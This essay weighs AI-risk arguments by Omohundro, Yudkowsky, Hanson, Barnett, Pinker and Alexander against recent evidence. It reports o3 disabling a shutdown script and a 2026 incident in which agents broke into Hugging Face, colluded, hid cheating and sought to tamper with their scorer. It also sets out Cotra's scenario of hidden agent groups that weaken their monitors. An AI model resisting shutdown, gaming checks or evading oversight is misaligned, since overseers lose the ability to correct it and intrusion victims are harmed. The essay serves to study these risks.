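Omohundro predicted in 2008 that a chess robot would gather resources and resist being unplugged, because both would help it win. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave several language models maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 model often disabled the shutdown script and carried on, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then stated clearly in the instructions that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared.

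So o3 may only have been confused about which order to obey. Its behaviour still fits part of Omohundro's argument, since he expected a machine to protect itself in order to complete its task, rather than because it valued survival itself. But a machine that cared only about its task wouldn't have obeyed once the order was made clearer.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a tougher test because nobody staged it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research learned from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Each agent was supposed to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag". The agents soon found a way to work out any flag without breaking in, so they had no need to steal answers. But they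 mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents wanted solutions to specific tasks, or passwords and computers that the whole group could use.

This is close to what Omohundro described. Nobody had told the agents to seek passwords or inside information about a scorer. They sought these things because they would help them pass a test. One reader of an investigator's account suggested that "rogue agency" was the wrong name for this and offered what they saw as a simpler explanation, that the system might just be trying very hard to complete its task and find it useful to hide information. That explanation is almost the same as Omohundro's.

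Other details fit his argument badly. Some agents volunteered to end their own runs early, risking failure, to collect information about the scorer for the rest. Omohundro's robot would never give up a game to help another robot. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often helped their "peers" when this did not benefit their own task.

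Nobody outside OpenAI knows where this behaviour came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants to find out whether particular training runs reinforced it. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the interviewer mentions the possibility that models pick up ideas about taking over the world from science fiction in their training data. If either explanation is right, the agents' behaviour is partly learned, and better training might remove that part. Omohundro made the broader claim that capable agents would develop such drives with almost any goal. The attack can't test that claim, because all these agents had much the same goal.

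Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer and entrepreneur, told Mounk that extinction by AI belongs in the same category as the risk that aliens might land tomorrow. Cotra thinks the July incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She imagines agents that keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, recruit each newer model and weaken the systems meant to catch them, while staff hand over more and more of the work. Her scenario is a guess, and she says the agents in July weren't pursuing such a long-term plan. But Kaplan's comparison is unconvincing too, because AI agents have already broken into a company.

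### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias about how superhuman AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought a small team with a few deep insights might write a program that improved itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind, perhaps within weeks. Hanson expected many competing projects to copy and trade improvements, so that none got far ahead. Yudkowsky thought the program's design mattered most for building such an AI, while Hanson emphasised a large stock of knowledge that people would have to build up slowly. He also thought engineers would probably copy human brains into computers before anyone worked out how to write an AI.

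Hanson's predictions about speed and concentration have held up better so far. No small team has pulled far ahead of the others. Several large companies with enormous computing budgets have produced successive generations of models, and when one took the lead, the others caught up fairly soon.

Yudkowsky and Hanson were each partly right about the ingredients of advanced AI. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in days from only the rules and beat earlier versions that had learned from human games. Go is a favourable case, because a program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything in the outside world. Language models also suggest that a fairly simple design can be very general, but they became general by absorbing a huge amount of knowledge from text written by millions of people. Hanson's prediction about copied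 brains has not come true.

Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that the leap hasn't had a chance to happen. He expected it once machines were doing the research, and people have directed most of it so far. Smooth progress in ability can also produce abrupt changes in behaviour. Cotra writes that six months before the Hugging Face attack, a typical case of cheating involved a single agent editing its own test. By July, more than a thousand agents were working together.

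The policy writer Dean Ball rejects the sudden version for a different reason. In his 2026 essay *2023*, he says AI will probably matter more than most earlier general-purpose technologies, but he doesn't believe a system would transform the world at once just by existing, leaving people no time to influence the result. Even a brilliant machine would have to work through factories, laws and customers. This extends Hanson's argument from the invention of AI to its use, and nothing so far contradicts it.

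### Knowing what people want

Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" describes someone who wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and a genie that grants the wish without keeping her safe. His wish left out almost everything he cared about. A chatbot would not interpret a request so literally. If you ask GPT-4 how to rescue someone's mother, it will suggest ways to get her out alive.

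Matthew Barnett, now at the AI company Mechanize, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 should make MIRI more optimistic. He thought MIRI had expected engineers to struggle first to build anything that could score outcomes as a person would, and then to make a machine pursue a high score. He stressed that MIRI had never expected AI to be too stupid to understand people. In his view, GPT-4 had largely solved the scoring problem, because people can ask it whether an outcome is good and it answers about as sensibly as an ordinary person.

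Barnett had quotations to support his reading. Nate Soares had written in 2016 that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used as an example the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting a goal into the machine's preferences. He argued that complicated human wishes make this harder because engineers have to install something large and intricate without getting it even slightly wrong. He compared better prediction of human judgements to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, a real improvement to a part that was never the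 main problem. He admitted that MIRI had not expected GPT-4. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim Barnett had not made.

Other readers tried to identify what the dispute was about. One proposed that an engineer could now specify human values in a single line of code, "call GPT and ask it what's good". Someone objected that an engineer could just as easily write "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers", which nobody thinks would solve alignment. But a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, while a language model could be part of the machine that makes the decision.

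Another reader had a more technical objection. Suppose that training favours simple goals, and that every extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that a network ends up with it. If human values take $K_h$ bits to describe and some rival goal takes $K_r$, then the rival is

$$2^{K_h-K_r}$$

times as likely. With 1,000 bits against 990, that is $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 times. Now give the network a much better understanding of the world, so that it can describe either goal with 900 fewer bits. Human values take only 100 bits, but the rival takes 90 and is still about 1,000 times as likely. Understanding people better helps only if it brings human values closer than it brings the alternatives. Nobody has measured these numbers, so the calculation shows that Barnett's optimism doesn't follow automatically, not that it is wrong.

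The historical record partly supports both sides. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein used the example of contraceptives to distinguish understanding what was intended from caring about it, so MIRI did not invent the distinction after GPT-4 appeared. But MIRI also wrote in its agenda that it was implausible to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks, and treated learning them as an open problem. Engineers have since made a lot of progress on that problem, which MIRI did not predict.

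It is less clear whether current models also care about what people want. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might only be imitating decency, but finds it simpler to suppose that its good behaviour carries over to new situations, as a person's would. He adds that this doesn't prove smarter machines will be easy to align. Another reader asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them.

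The Hugging Face transcripts contain the best real example of what MIRI feared. The agents called any other agent that had seen a reverse-engineered flag "poisoned" because they thought the scorer would disqualify it. They evidently knew the test's designers would consider reverse-engineering the flags cheating, and they worked to hide it.

### Centuries away

Few people would now expect human-level AI to take hundreds of years, the timescale that Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars implied. Even Kaplan, who regards extinction by AI as "a made-up risk", has argued that something like AGI may already exist.

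In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Alexander collected predictions that had held up poorly. In 2022 the critic Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing in such ways, but GPT-4 could answer the question. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. Alexander writes that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. If that result is correct, models went from failing at simple addition to solving research problems in mathematics in about four years.

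Ng does deserve credit for arguing that nobody in 2015 knew the basic design of a human-level machine. MIRI's work on machines that decide by proving theorems suggests he was right. Oren Etzioni was more cautious than Ng about dates. Most of the researchers he polled expected superintelligence after 2041, which could still prove correct. His conclusion that the danger lay "beyond the foreseeable horizon" seems to have held up less well, because AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers within ten years.

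Worried people have misjudged dates too. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in April 2025, describes a superintelligence that pretends to be safe and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, pointed out in late November that the forecasters had called 2027 the single most likely year, and that it was about six weeks away. (Their median dates were somewhat later.)

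### Work done too early

Ng also thought nobody could do anything useful about superhuman AI yet. He has been mostly right about MIRI's mathematics. The engineers who built today's chatbots did not need logical induction or cooperation by proof, and MIRI itself lost faith in its research.

Learning from human feedback is the obvious counterexample. Christiano, Leike and colleagues published a paper in which they used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Five years later, the same approach worked on far larger systems and made ChatGPT usable. A sceptic can reply that the idea of training on human ratings was older, so somebody would probably have developed the method anyway, for commercial reasons. The method also doesn't solve the worst problem, because a model trained on people's approval can learn to get it by misleading them.

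Timing seems to explain most of the difference. Christiano and colleagues worked with the learning methods of their day, which turned out to be the ones that mattered. MIRI started years earlier and had to guess which methods would matter. So Ng's objection would have been reasonable in 2005, but it was out of date within two years of his making it.

Early theory may also have helped people know what to look for. After the Hugging Face attack, METR wanted investigators to ask whether agents had tried to deceive people, whether copies of a model had colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had described a machine that hides its goals from its trainers, though no known system did so at the time. METR might have thought of its questions without their work, since any investigator might ask about deception.

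### Pinker and Alexander

Sceptics also objected that "smarter than people" may not mean anything definite, an objection that doesn't depend on dates. Pinker and Alexander were already on opposite sides of this in 2022. In a post on that exchange, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled that Pinker, Marcus and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

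The argument resumed on 20 September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) refused in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs. He praised Alexander but stood by his view that most stories of AI doom are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser. According to IT Home, a Chinese news site that relayed a report by The Decoder, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled agents seriously, and wants careful engineering and independent oversight.

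Pinker's theoretical objection, as Alexander quotes it, is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power, on a scale that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an omniscient machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

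Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again, and that this is enough for his argument. He also cited research showing that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that rats and primates show similar patterns. For language models, he cited Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the differences in the models' scores on tests from grammar to software engineering. He compared Pinker's argument to a joke paper from 2017, which "proved" that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

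The cruise ship is a good answer, and a little algebra shows how far it goes. Suppose that a machine scores $a_i$ and a person scores $b_i$ on ability $i$. If the machine is ahead on every ability, then

$$\sum_i w_i a_i > \sum_i w_i b_i$$

for any positive weights $w_i$, so it doesn't matter how much anyone thinks each ability should count. But suppose the machine scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in housework, while the person scores 50 and 80. With equal weights the person wins by 65 to 55. If mathematics counts for 70%, the machine wins by 69 to 59. In that situation Pinker is right, and the question of who is smarter has no single answer. Alexander accepts that today's models are still uneven in this way. He expects them to pass people eventually even at what they do worst, which is a forecast about progress and not something the algebra can supply.

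The 80% figure doesn't close the gap, because it comes from comparing AI models with one another. Larger models may beat smaller ones at nearly everything without resembling a person. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* similarly objects to claims that models have risen from preschool to high-school level, because they assume that intelligence has equal steps, like centimetres. Nobody has shown that it does. But Alexander's argument requires only that intelligence can be ranked, just as a ship can be bigger than a person even if nobody can measure either.

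Pinker's remark about experiments is harder to answer. Dean Ball makes a similar point when he complains that some safety advocates argue in a circle by saying that a superintelligence could do anything because it is a superintelligence. A machine can't work out how a new drug affects the liver by thinking alone, but it can run experiments. The agents in July set "tripwires" that returned information about how the scorer worked. Such experiments are quick on a computer but would take much longer in a laboratory, so Pinker's limit should slow a machine down more in biology than in hacking.

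### Did the community hasten what it feared?

IT Home's summary of Pinker's letter adds that many of the people driving the AI race come from the group that had been warning about it. Sam Altman made a similar point approvingly in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know what influenced OpenAI's founding.

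The rest of the historical evidence supports him. DeepMind found an early investor through the Singularity Summit, OpenAI's founders had admired *Superintelligence*, and people who left OpenAI after a dispute over safety founded a competitor, Anthropic. Safety researchers also developed ChatGPT's training method.

Some of the harshest criticism now comes from inside the movement. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, told Shapira in an interview that Yudkowsky had wanted his team at MIRI to build an AI and use it for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. She called this a coup and said he had never considered whether he had any right to "usurp the entire world". Shapira defended Yudkowsky, arguing that his plan to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes already allowed for people's consent, that he would probably have involved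 more people as the work advanced, and that critics were asking too much of the man who had laid the movement's foundations. Elmore's charge is a fair description of Yudkowsky's plan in 2004, but MIRI never came close to building a superintelligence, so its own project can't have brought AGI any closer.

The case against the charge is that the technology came from elsewhere. Neither deep learning nor the network design behind GPT, which came from Google, owed anything to MIRI or FHI. Someone would probably have built very large language models without Bostrom or Yudkowsky. But although Google had the design first, OpenAI turned it into GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The community therefore seems to have brought the race between companies forward, perhaps by a few years, and to have had much less effect on the science. No one can measure either effect, because no one knows how the 2010s would have gone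 without *Superintelligence*.

Safety-minded people at the companies can say that the race would have happened without them, and with fewer safeguards. Each of them may be right. This is also what we would expect from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, since every team that distrusts the others has a reason to join.

### What only a superintelligence could test

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives too little evidence that everyone will die. They have an interest in the question, since their critics say that their own work at Mechanize will destroy the world. But Barnett had made a similar criticism before, writing that MIRI's researchers rarely predict anything new that would happen before the catastrophe.

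MIRI's theory partly explains why. Its researchers think engineers can learn from mistakes with weak systems, but will get only one try with the first system able to overpower them. Barnett and colleagues answer that engineers made each model from GPT-1 to GPT-5 safer by fixing the faults of the previous one. A LessWrong reader agreed that this had worked, but said it had no bearing on the one critical try. If a deceptive machine would behave well until it was strong enough to win, both sides would expect good behaviour before that point, so such behaviour isn't evidence for either side.

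The sceptics' claims are also hard to check. LeCun's assurance that people will be able to correct a very powerful machine is no easier to check than Yudkowsky's claim that they won't, and nobody has built a machine whose knowledge would show where Pinker's limits lie. Nobody can yet test whether an intelligence explosion would follow once machines did all the research, though that would take only a very good automated researcher, not a superintelligence.

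Bad behaviour by AI agents is more informative than good behaviour. The agents in July cheated early and clumsily and left written evidence, which a patient schemer would not do, and their mistakes gave OpenAI something to fix. That favours Barnett's view that problems will be repaired gradually. Cotra, however, thinks this might be the last clear warning, because later agents could cover their tracks better and companies could play down what they find.

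She has at least made a prediction that people can check soon. At the end of August 2026, she wrote that the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden group of their own inside an AI company within six months, or by the end of February 2027. To check it, outsiders would need the kind of access to transcripts that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood for one week in July.
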